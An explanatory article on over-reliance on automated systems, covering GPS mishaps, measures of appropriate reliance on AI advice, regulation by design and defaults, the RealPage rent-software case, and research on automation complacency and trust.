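# Over-reliance on automated systems and responsibility for its outcomes

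## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on an automated system means following the system when it is wrong, or not checking its output when a check would have been worth the effort. The system can be an autopilot, an alarm, a navigation app or a chatbot. The opposite fault, under-reliance, means rejecting a system's output when it is right. Older research on both mostly covered aircraft, ships and industrial plants. Much of the recent work concerns people who receive a recommendation from artificial intelligence (AI) and make the final decision themselves.

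In an everyday case from Forest Grove, Oregon, a 46-year-old woman followed Google Maps onto a flooded road. Firefighters said that signs clearly marked the closure, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Driver follows Google Maps down closed, flooded road*. She drove about a quarter of a mile past the barricade before her car got stuck in waist-deep water and the current pushed it into a ditch. The case raises three questions that recur throughout the subject: why she followed the route, how often following such a route goes wrong, and who is responsible when it does.

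Some drivers follow their GPS even after seeing a warning against the route. In January 2026 a trucker got his tractor-trailer stuck on a one-lane bridge in Arizona after passing signs that barred trailers and trucks over 40 feet. CDLLife's *Truck driver ignored signs and followed GPS before getting stuck* reports that he admitted to state police that he had seen the signs and said he had kept going because of his GPS. News stories cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because they leave out drivers who arrive without incident.

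Responsibility for an outcome depends on who contributed to it, and four roles recur. The supplier makes the system (here Google). The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a haulage firm that fits navigation units in its trucks. The operator works with the system, and the affected person bears its results. The Oregon driver was both operator and affected person, and there was no deployer. *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, a September 2026 article from the Serbian outlet Kurir, describes an incident in Scotland in which some of the affected people were not operators. Google Maps showed part of the A9, a main road, as closed when it was open. Cars, campers and a large coach took the suggested detour down a single-track road, where a ten-minute drive could take 45 minutes. Residents, who had not chosen the route, complained that the traffic had almost shut them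 in.

The supplier may itself rely on other people's data. Esri, a mapping-software company, lets road agencies pass their closures on to Google Maps and Waze, and more than 100 communities contribute. Mitchell, in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*, observes that even a short delay in that data puts a wrong route in front of the public. Blame for a wrong route can also fall on more than one party, as in a lawsuit that Fortune (2023) covered. Google Maps had allegedly directed a North Carolina man named Paxson across a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier, and he drove off the edge and died. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs, whereas the driver in Oregon had ignored a barricade. Paxson's widow blamed both those responsible for the directions and those responsible for the bridge.

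### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary goes back to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley, at the Catholic University of America and Honeywell's technology centre, divided people's dealings with automation into four. *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of the automation. *Misuse* is their word for over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. (Writers on AI now mostly keep "misuse" for deliberate harm such as fraud, so over-reliance is the clearer term.)

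*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, and it is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If an alarm sounds falsely in only 1 per cent of safe moments, but the danger is present in one moment out of 1,000, the operator will hear about ten false alarms for every real one and may understandably stop listening.

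*Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for how it affects human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This matters for responsibility because an operator's mistake may stem from a decision that the supplier or deployer made years earlier.

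Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone does the wrong thing because the system recommended it, as the Oregon driver did. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, when the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Two tendencies lie behind such errors. Automation bias is letting a recommendation replace one's own search for evidence, and automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely when it has rarely failed.

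### Trust, reliance and dependence

Confusing trust with reliance has muddled much research. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust the automation but leave it off because she has no time to engage it. People may also rely on someone they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, mention a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

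A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated at .425 with whether they actually followed its advice, which accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Dependence is reliance that has become hard to end because skills, staff or alternatives are gone. A commuter who follows the app on roads she knows relies on it, while a courier who never learned the city and carries no map also depends on it. Neither relying nor depending on a system is necessarily a mistake, since the system may nearly always be right. Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) uses a questionnaire to score "dependent" and "strategic"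 reliance separately, and the two scores were only weakly related (r = .19). The answers are self-reported, though, and the scale's "dependent" may not exactly match the definition here.

### Four outcomes and two rates

To find out whether advice changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. In the usual procedure, which comes from the study of human advice, the participant judges a case alone, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final answer. If the task has two possible answers and the first judgement differs from the advice, exactly one of the two is right. The participant can keep the first answer or switch to the advice, so there are four possible outcomes. The last column of the table gives the counts for an invented run of 100 cases.

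| Person's first judgement | System's advice | Final decision | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct switch | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Wrong refusal (under-reliance) | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct refusal | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Wrong switch (over-reliance) | 12 |
| Same as the advice | Right or wrong | Keeps the shared answer | None | 40 |

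Schemmer and colleagues build two rates on these outcomes:

- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the system right.
- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the system wrong.

In the example, the person was wrong and the system right in 40 cases. She switched to the system's answer in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, which means she takes good advice fairly well. She was right and the system wrong in 20 cases. She kept her own answer in 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40, which means she resists bad advice poorly.

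The other 40 cases provide no information about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a person's first judgement matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or kept to her own view. The paper's task, telling colds from influenza and dengue fever, has three possible answers, so the person and the system can also disagree and both be wrong. The two rates exclude those cases too.

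Measuring a person's reliance requires both rates. A person who always follows the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. Schemmer and colleagues regard a perfect score on both as a theoretical limit, because some of a system's errors are random and no one could recognise them.

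### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

Two simpler measures are common in the literature, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. In the example, the agreement fraction is 82 out of 100 and the switch fraction is 42 out of 60. Both look high, but they don't show over-reliance on their own because neither measure accounts for whether the system was correct.

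A high agreement fraction and a high rate of following the system's errors do not by themselves show over-reliance. Suppose a system is right 99 per cent of the time, the person is right 50 per cent of the time, and nothing distinguishes the system's rare errors from its successes. Her best policy is to follow it every time, which gives her an agreement fraction of 100 per cent and means she goes along with every error. If she could learn to spot a pattern in the errors, following the system every time may be over-reliance, because judging case by case may be more accurate than either she or the system is alone.

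The 100 cases show that the rate of agreement with a system is a poor measure of how well a person judges when to rely on it. Suppose the shared answer was right in 30 of the 40 cases where the person and the system agreed from the start. In the other 60, an ideal judge who always knew which answer was right would switch to the system's answer 40 times and keep her own 20 times. She would end up agreeing with the system in 80 of the 100 cases and get 90 right. The person in the example agrees in 82, almost the same number, but gets only 68 right.

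In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Eight experiments reported agreement fractions and eight reported switch fractions, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that neither measure shows whether reliance was appropriate. The experiments also differed in how they counted over-reliance. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view and counted every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person had made the same mistake unaided. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes those cases. The person in the example followed 22 of 30 wrong recommendations (73 per cent) on the traditional count and 12 of 20 (60 per cent) on the narrower one.

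Over-reliance can also be judged by either the outcome or the policy the person followed. The Scottish drivers over-relied if judged by the outcome, because the closure was false. Their policy was probably reasonable in most cases, since the app is usually right about closures and they met nothing on the road to contradict it. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check would reveal it, times the loss it would prevent, exceeds the time and effort of checking. The barricade in Oregon made it far more likely that the system was wrong, and heeding it would have meant only a detour for her.

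### A benchmark from decision theory

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier studies. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, it looks as if she should have followed the AI more. But researchers who break down the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice. The 100 cases show the same contradiction. The person gets 50 right alone and 68 with advice, while the system gets 70, so she would have done better by always following it. But she wrongly switched to the system's answer 12 times and wrongly refused it only 10 times.

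They address this by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own (0.70 in the example). They then compare her score with the score a perfectly rational decision-maker could have achieved with the same information by choosing between the human answer and the AI's in each case.

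| Decision-maker | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the person's first judgement | 50 |
| Always the system (the baseline) | 70 |
| The person with advice | 68 |
| Rational chooser held to the person's 42 switches | 88 |
| Rational chooser with a free hand (the benchmark) | 90 |

The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always trusting oneself or always trusting the AI. The gap between baseline and benchmark, 20 points here, is the most that choosing case by case could add, and the framework expresses losses as shares of it. The rational chooser, who must switch 42 times, accepts all 40 good recommendations and two bad ones. Following the system at the wrong rate therefore loses 2 points, or 0.10 of the gap, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The remaining 20 points between 88 and 68, or 1.00 of the gap, are discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell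 good advice from bad.

The remedy is therefore to help this person see when the system fails, because being more sceptical in general would make her less accurate. If she switched answers a tenth less often across the board, she would lose three correct answers and regain about one. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but they lost little from this excess compared with what they lost by accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

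The figure of 90 generously assumes that the available clues would let a rational chooser sort every case correctly. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption for their upper estimate, and check it against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. The assumption matters because whether a reliance level is too high depends on what the person could have known. With perfect clues, the right reliance level in the example is 40 out of 60, or 0.67, and the person at 0.70 slightly over-relies. If the clues were worthless, the best policy would be to follow the system every time, and the same person would be under-relying. Her record suggests the clues were somewhere in between, since she got 38 of the 60 disagreements right, and switching at random in 70 per cent of them would have got about 34.

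### What the measures leave out

All of these measures need a correct answer to score against. Questions about routes or diagnoses usually have one, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions, which people also ask AI systems, may not. The framework of Guo and colleagues also assumes a choice between two answers. Someone estimating a price or a prison term can settle on a figure between her own estimate and the system's, which makes it unclear how much she relied on the system.

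The experiments also differ from the situations that cause concern. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI. Twenty studies asked participants for their own judgement before showing them the advice. Few drivers choose a route before they open a navigation app, and being asked to make a judgement may make people think harder than they otherwise would. This procedure is least suited to measuring omission errors. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, had no recommendation to accept or refuse, only a navigation system that appeared to be working.

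## How dependence shapes behaviour without a written rule

People often follow a system without forming their own view, because its option is already in effect or because choosing another would take effort. No law requires drivers to take an app's route or new employees to save 3 per cent of their pay, yet a great many do. Some scholars of law and technology argue that tools and institutions regulate conduct in such cases, because whoever designs the tool decides which actions are easy and which are hard, and people mostly act accordingly.

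The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave the claim its best-known form. He identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, meaning the physical or technical setting. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, applies them to the sale of pornography to children. Laws ban the sale, norms lead people to shun the seller, and the price deters children with little money. Architecture helps too, because a child at a shop counter can't easily hide his age. On the internet of the 1990s the seller couldn't see the buyer, so the same laws and norms achieved less. Lessig calls online architecture "code", meaning the software and hardware that make a network what it is.

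Network Law Review's *The Not-So-Pathetic Dot Theory* quotes the passage in which Lessig depicts the regulated person as a "pathetic dot" and describes the regulation of the dot as "the sum of these four constraints". A government can therefore get the same result by different means. To slow traffic, it can use law, by lowering the speed limit, or architecture, by building speed bumps. The essay's title suggests that not everyone agrees the dot is so helpless.

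*Regulation by Software* (2005) argues that Lessig was wrong to equate software with physical architecture. Software applies fixed rules, may hide them, leaves the user no way to ignore them, and can fail suddenly. A speed bump slows every car alike, whereas a program can apply a different, hidden rule to each user. A user can't get past a program that rejects her password, but she can easily decline a suggested route or price. If people follow such suggestions as though they had no choice, the explanation has to include how they came to depend on the system, not just the code.

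### Duties built into objects

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) approaches the same subject through everyday objects. He describes a morning when, in a bad mood, he decided to break the law by driving without his seat belt. A red light flashed, then an alarm sounded, and he gave in. The law already required him to wear the belt, but the car's engineers had added a means of enforcement that needed no police officer and relied very little on the driver's conscience.

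Latour's other main example is a door. People ought to close a door behind them in winter, but they forget. The owner of the building can try to train every visitor, pay a porter, or fit a hydraulic door-closer. Latour uses the word "delegation" for handing a task over to a device. The device also imposes requirements on its users, which he calls "prescription". Pushing against the piston takes some strength, so small children and frail old people struggle with the door, although nobody wrote a rule to keep them out. On a freezing day in Paris, after a door-closer had stopped working, somebody posted a handwritten notice asking people to keep the door closed, a rule the building had not needed while the device worked.

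Madeleine Akrich, Latour's colleague, used the word "script" for the assumptions about users that designers build into an object. Her 1992 essay *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* describes a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for poorer countries. They gave it non-standard plugs and wires of fixed length so that unskilled owners could not damage it by tampering. When a kit broke, ordinary parts from a local shop did not fit, so its owner depended on the supplier.

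### Winner's bridges and Joerges's rebuttal

The designers in Latour's and Akrich's examples had fairly innocent aims. The political theorist Langdon Winner considered whether a designer might use an object to pursue an aim he would not want to put in writing. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island, outside New York City, are unusually low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner writes in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low so that buses could not pass. This would make it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, to reach the beaches.

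Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls the story of the bridges counterfactual. If it were true, the bridges would have enforced segregation for decades without a written rule. But the authorities already barred buses and commercial vehicles from these parkways, and other roads led to the beaches. The best-known example of a rule hidden in an object therefore had an ordinary written rule behind it. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to two critics, Joerges (1999) added that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. He was interested in how scholars hand down such parables until hardly anyone questions them. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) still discuss the bridges before moving on to social media algorithms.

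Winner's general claim does not depend on the bridge example, because it does not require anyone to have bad intentions. In *Artefacts & politics*, Lockton separates Winner's examples of deliberate control from technologies whose political effects nobody intended. The unintended kind is more relevant to automated systems, whose designers usually want only to save time or sell a product.

### How an option comes to bind

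The mechanical tomato harvester, one of the unintended cases in Winner's essay, shows how an option can come to bind people. Researchers at the University of California fixed the option when they developed a machine that harvested a row of tomatoes in a single pass. People then organised their work around it. Plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes that could survive the machine, and growers with enough land paid more than $50,000 for each harvester.

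Next, the alternatives dwindled. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and tens of thousands of jobs were lost. Alternatives can also dwindle because people lose skills they no longer practise, or because rival suppliers close. Eventually, switching back becomes so expensive that people are effectively forced to stay with the system. A tomato grower was free to go back to picking by hand, but few could have afforded to, because they would have had to find workers who had left the trade and then compete with farms that had lower costs.

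Whether an option reaches that point depends heavily on whether each person who adopts it makes refusing harder for the rest. Imagine 100 people who would each rather refuse. The first would pay up to $1 to do so, the second up to $2, and so on up to $100. If refusing costs $10, ten people go along with the option. Suppose each person who goes along adds 50 cents to the cost of refusing, because shops and services adapt to the majority. The cost rises to $15, five more people join, and the cost rises again, until it settles at about $20 with about 20 people going along. If each person adds $1 instead, the cost rises to $20, then $30, and keeps rising until everyone has joined. In both versions, refusing costs $10 at first and nobody is ordered to go along.

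This kind of dependence affects behaviour much as a written rule does, but it differs from a rule in ways that matter to the people subject to it.

| | Written rule | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it announced? | Usually, because the body that makes it publishes it | Often not; people notice it when they try to do something else |
| Can a person break it? | Yes, at the risk of a penalty | There is nothing to break; a person can refuse, and pays in time, money or lost access |
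| Who can contest it? | Those it affects, often before a court or tribunal | Customers can complain or leave; outsiders may have nobody to appeal to |
| Who can change it? | The body that made it, by a known procedure | The supplier or deployer, sometimes overnight and without consultation |

### A pension default that people can leave

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Automatic enrolment in a workplace pension is the standard example of how strongly defaults can steer people. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large American company's 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through the employer. New employees had to sign up for the plan until April 1998, when the company began enrolling them at 3 per cent of pay unless they opted out. Participation was 86 per cent among employees hired after the change, against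 49 per cent among those hired in the year before it who had been with the company for a similar time.

The default influenced how people saved as well as whether they did. About 60 per cent of the participants hired under automatic enrolment kept both the 3 per cent rate and the cautious fund the company had picked, which almost nobody had chosen together when employees had to decide for themselves. Some of them would probably have saved more if they had chosen for themselves. Many employees seem to have taken the company's default rate as advice.

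These early figures made defaults look more binding than they are, because people who have to sign up themselves often do so later. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that, among employees hired before automatic enrolment, about 25 per cent participated after one month, about 55 per cent after two, and 80 per cent by the twentieth month. Much of a default's effect in the first year therefore comes from bringing forward a decision that people would have made anyway.

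Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured how much extra saving remains in the long run at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. Each policy applied only to people hired after a certain date, so they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as the pioneering papers led readers to do, gives an average increase in saving of 2.6 per cent of income. The 2024 paper's fullest estimate is 0.6 per cent, which is 77 per cent smaller.

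Several things account for the gap. Employees outside the automatic plans raised their own contributions over time and caught up. Many people left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42 per cent of the money in their accounts as cash. Many people also refused the automatic increases. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the increase on the first date it was due, 36 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third.

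Choi and colleagues warn that their sample of firms is small. The investment company Vanguard reports higher acceptance in its own plans, at 60 to 63 per cent over the first three years. When Choi and colleagues assumed acceptance at that level, the estimated effect of combining automatic enrolment with automatic increases rose only from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of income. Even under that assumption, the default raised long-run saving by much less than the participation figures had led people to expect.

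The pension default steers people but constrains them only loosely, because the alternatives remain available. Opting out takes a form or a few clicks, and it gets no harder when colleagues stay in. The British evidence is harder to interpret. Opt-outs did not rise significantly when the minimum contribution went from 2 to 5 and then to 8 per cent of income. But as Choi and colleagues note, the employer contribution that people lost by leaving also rose over that period, from 1 to 2 to 3 per cent of income. Employees may have stayed in out of inertia or because leaving had become expensive, and the opt-out figures do not show which.

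Pension law also shows how Lessig's constraints combine. In the United States, the SECURE 2.0 Act requires most 401(k) plans established after 29 December 2022 to enrol eligible employees automatically and to raise their savings rate over time. Employers must follow this written rule, but employees face only a default, which they can opt out of.

### Navigation apps and people who never chose them

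An employee can opt out of a pension default she dislikes, but a resident can't opt out of her street becoming an app's short cut, because she isn't the one using the app. The Scottish households that a detour nearly shut in were in this position because of a false report of a closure, but the same thing happens when the app is working properly. The app calculates that a side street would save a few minutes, enough drivers follow the suggestion, and a quiet road becomes part of a commuting route without any authority deciding that it should.

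Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, responded to the apps' routing with a written rule. In January 2018 it closed about 60 side streets to non-residents during rush hours, with fines of up to $200. Everyone could read the ordinance, and drivers could break it if they were willing to risk the fine. A woman from a neighbouring town challenged it in court, and a state judge struck it down that August. Leonia's residents had no comparable way to challenge the apps' routing, which had put a heavy burden on them for years.

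Drivers can refuse a navigation app's suggestions, but a courier who never learned the city depends on the app far more than a commuter who uses the same one and knows the roads. A tool's design alone therefore doesn't determine how much people depend on it.

### RealPage's recommended rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment managers. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that it helped competing landlords coordinate their prices. The Department's amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025) describes how a recommendation can become hard to refuse. These allegations were not tested at trial because RealPage settled with the Department.

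According to the complaint, two of RealPage's products, AIRM and YieldStar, estimate demand every night for each floor plan in a building, partly from competitors' confidential data. In the morning, the property manager can accept the recommended price, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different price. She can accept many recommendations at once but has to refuse them one at a time, with a written business reason for each, and preferring another price is not a sufficient reason. A pricing adviser, usually from RealPage, reviews the refusal and takes any disagreement to the regional manager, who is typically the property manager's boss.

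An auto-accept function can remove even the morning decision. Its default limits let through any change of up to 3 per cent in a day and 8 per cent in a week. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that reluctant landlords switch it on with the limits at zero, so that in later conversations the advisers would only have to argue for wider limits. Landlords who bought the advisory service agreed to use only the software when quoting rents to prospective tenants, and to change their leasing agents' commissions to reward revenue growth. On this account, RealPage sped up the process that the tomato harvester set off by accident, by getting its clients to organise around the recommendation, shutting out the alternatives and making it harder to deviate.

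Landlords accepted between 40 and 50 per cent of RealPage's recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price for the floor plan was within 1 per cent of it, or $20 on a rent of $2,000. Nearly 60 per cent of final prices were within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation, and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent.

The wider bands, which the Department treats as evidence of influence, are weak evidence because a manager could easily agree with the software by accident. If the software recommends raising a rent by 3 per cent, a manager who ignores it and keeps the previous day's rent is still within 5 per cent of the recommendation. The acceptance rate can also understate the influence. After the manager enters a price for the floor plan, the software uses competitors' data again to price the individual apartments.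 The Department argues that even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would have charged rents that reflected this data.

RealPage has pointed out that landlords are free to reject its recommendations. The Department replied, as PBS reported, that rejecting one often takes several steps, including a conversation with someone from RealPage. Both statements can be true, and the dispute is about how hard it can be to refuse before the freedom to refuse stops mattering.

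In November 2025 the two sides reached a settlement under which RealPage accepted three years of oversight by a monitor, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* explains that any non-public data the company uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and that the settlement included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. Other terms concern how easily users can reject a recommended price. According to the law firm Reed Smith, users must set their own auto-accept limits, and RealPage may not require anyone to accept a recommendation. RealPage denied any wrongdoing and presented the deal as a way to avoid long litigation.

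A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In July the Department of Justice proposed a judgment against one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, that would forbid it to use outside software that obliges it to accept recommended rents or pays it for doing so (*Proposed Final Judgment*, 2026). Renters pursued the landlords separately, and in October 2026 a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). North Carolina's own case was still active when WSOC-TV covered the approval of the federal settlement.

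The landlords may not have over-relied on the software. If its recommendations raised their revenue, following them made sense for the landlords, and renters, who had no part in the decision, bore the cost. A measure of whether the operator's reliance was appropriate would not include that harm, because it is based on how well the advice serves the operator's own goal.

### How far the comparison with law holds

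The main objection to calling dependence a kind of regulation is that people remain free to refuse. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. A man who hands his money to a gunman was obliged to do so but had no duty to. Dependence can oblige people in this sense without creating a duty. A property manager who enters her own price has broken no law and wronged nobody, although she may have to explain herself to her boss. The pension figures also count against any strong version of the claim, since more than half of the employees in the 21 plans did not go along with the first automatic increase.

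Many defaults are also welcome. An employee who never fills in the pension form must be either enrolled or left out, and both outcomes are defaults. A default that most people would have chosen anyway saves them an evening of reading, and the others need only a few minutes to change it. A person who had to choose every setting on every device would have little time for the decisions she cares about.

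Three legal scholars argue against relying on this freedom. In a 2017 article, Karen Yeung raises concerns about "hypernudging", her term for systems that keep adjusting the options each person sees according to data about them. The person may not know what the system left out, or that it is steering them at all. Roger Brownsword worries about designs that remove an option altogether, because people then stop asking what they ought to do and ask only what they can do, and nobody can disobey on grounds of conscience. Mireille Hildebrandt worries that people will lose the chance to argue. Written law needs interpretation, so a person can dispute in court what a rule means and whether it covers their case, while software that applies itself may leave no moment at which to object. All three fear that steering by design bypasses the notice, reasons and chance to appeal that people are owed under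 the law.

Their argument is weaker against automatic enrolment, because the employer tells employees about the plan and lets them opt out. It is stronger where a supposedly optional output decides the outcome, as when a lender always follows a credit score, or when a public body's staff cannot record an exception because their software does not allow it. It is strongest for people who do not use the system themselves. Nobody told renters how the software had arrived at their rent, and they could not refuse the recommendation because it was not addressed to them.

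Written law often falls short of the same standard. Few people read the statutes that bind them, and an appeal can cost more than the matter is worth. But a court could hear the challenge to Leonia's ordinance because the town had published it and had to defend it. Renters in the RealPage case had to sue dozens of landlords to get a hearing. The federal settlement sets rules about data and auto-accept, but it gives the landlord, not the renter, the right to refuse a recommended rent.

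## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

A property manager who accepts every recommended rent without looking may have stopped paying attention, may trust the software, or may have decided that checking isn't worth her time. The reason matters when something goes wrong, because a manager whose attention lapsed would have wanted to catch the error, while one who weighed the time checking takes against its benefit may have been right to skip it.

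### Attention

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the attention problem, based on industrial process plants and some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, yet they usually leave an operator to watch the automation and step in when it fails.

Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and somebody then has to watch for failures of the alarm, which are also rare. One traditional remedy was to make operators write down the readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without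 noticing what they are.

Even an operator who never tired would struggle to check the computer's decisions. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator can't follow each decision as it happens, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what she should base her judgement on. She may also notice a developing fault late, because an automatic controller compensates for it and keeps the readings normal until it no longer can. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of the paper, also concludes that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

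Bainbridge's conclusion that the human monitor has "an impossible task" is too strong for many of the systems people use now. A driver can't retrace how a navigation app compared thousands of routes, but she can see a barricade on the road. Checking an answer is also often much easier than producing it, as with a crossword. Bainbridge's argument applies best where the operator's only evidence is what the system shows.

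Research on vigilance suggests that monitoring is hard work, rather than too easy to hold people's attention. According to Grier (2003), people on long watches carry a substantial workload and report growing restlessness, fatigue, sleepiness and headaches. These findings fit the view that they miss signals because sustained attention has used up their capacity to concentrate. If that is right, a monitor who is told to concentrate harder may be unable to.

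Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported an experiment on how people monitor automation while doing other work. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

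After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. The constant condition included both consistently good and consistently poor automation, so the result isn't only about systems that are usually right. Consistent reliability seems to matter too, perhaps because varying reliability gives people a reason to keep checking.

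The most informative result came from participants who had nothing to do except monitor the system. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Boredom can't easily explain this, since these people had the least to do. A likelier explanation is that people with several tasks give their attention to the ones that need it, and a task that a machine is already doing comes last. (Bainbridge's half-hour limit may still hold in a real plant, where faults are far rarer than they can be in an experiment that has to count them.)

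On this reading, the participants had shifted their attention from the automated routine to steering the simulated aircraft, which may have been sensible because nobody else was going to steer it. Whether they over-relied on the routine depends on how much harm a missed malfunction would have done compared with a lapse in steering.

### Trust

Trust affects whether an operator tries to catch errors. Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude and examined how closely it matches a system's abilities. They call a good match calibration. People are likely to over-rely on a system if they trust it more than its abilities warrant, and to under-use it if they trust it less.

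Trust can fail to match reliability in two other ways. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's ability. Someone whose trust has poor resolution trusts an app that is right 80 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. "Specificity" is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or time. A driver whose trust is highly specific might trust an app's arrival times but doubt its reports of road closures, especially on the morning after a storm.

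According to Lee and See, people can base their trust in a system on what it has done so far, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. A track record is the easiest of these to get, but it only covers conditions in which the system has already been used. A driver who also knows that a navigation app gets some of its closure data from local road agencies can infer that it may not yet show a closure that began ten minutes ago, even if she has never known it to be wrong.

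When errors are rare, it takes a long time to learn from them how reliable a system is. Suppose an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time slips to 85 per cent. Over 20 decisions, the average number of errors rises from two to three. But an aid that hadn't changed would make three or more errors in about a third of such runs, so the user can't tell much from seeing three. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with aids that start out 75 or 90 per cent reliable and then lose 5 or 10 per cent, or nothing. The operators get no alert and have to infer any change from a few errors, some of which are due to chance.

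In everyday use, a person who doesn't check a system may never find out that it was wrong. Her trust stays high partly because she doesn't see the evidence that would lower it. Lee and See also describe the reverse problem, in which someone who distrusts a system leaves it switched off, so she doesn't see it work and has no reason to change her mind.

Fluent, confident output can make people trust a system more even when it is no more accurate. Lee and See describe people as forming trust by analysing the evidence, by analogy with things they already know, and by how the interaction feels. Analysis takes effort, so a busy person relies more on the other two. Lee and See drew on research in which visitors judged the trustworthiness of websites partly by their appearance.

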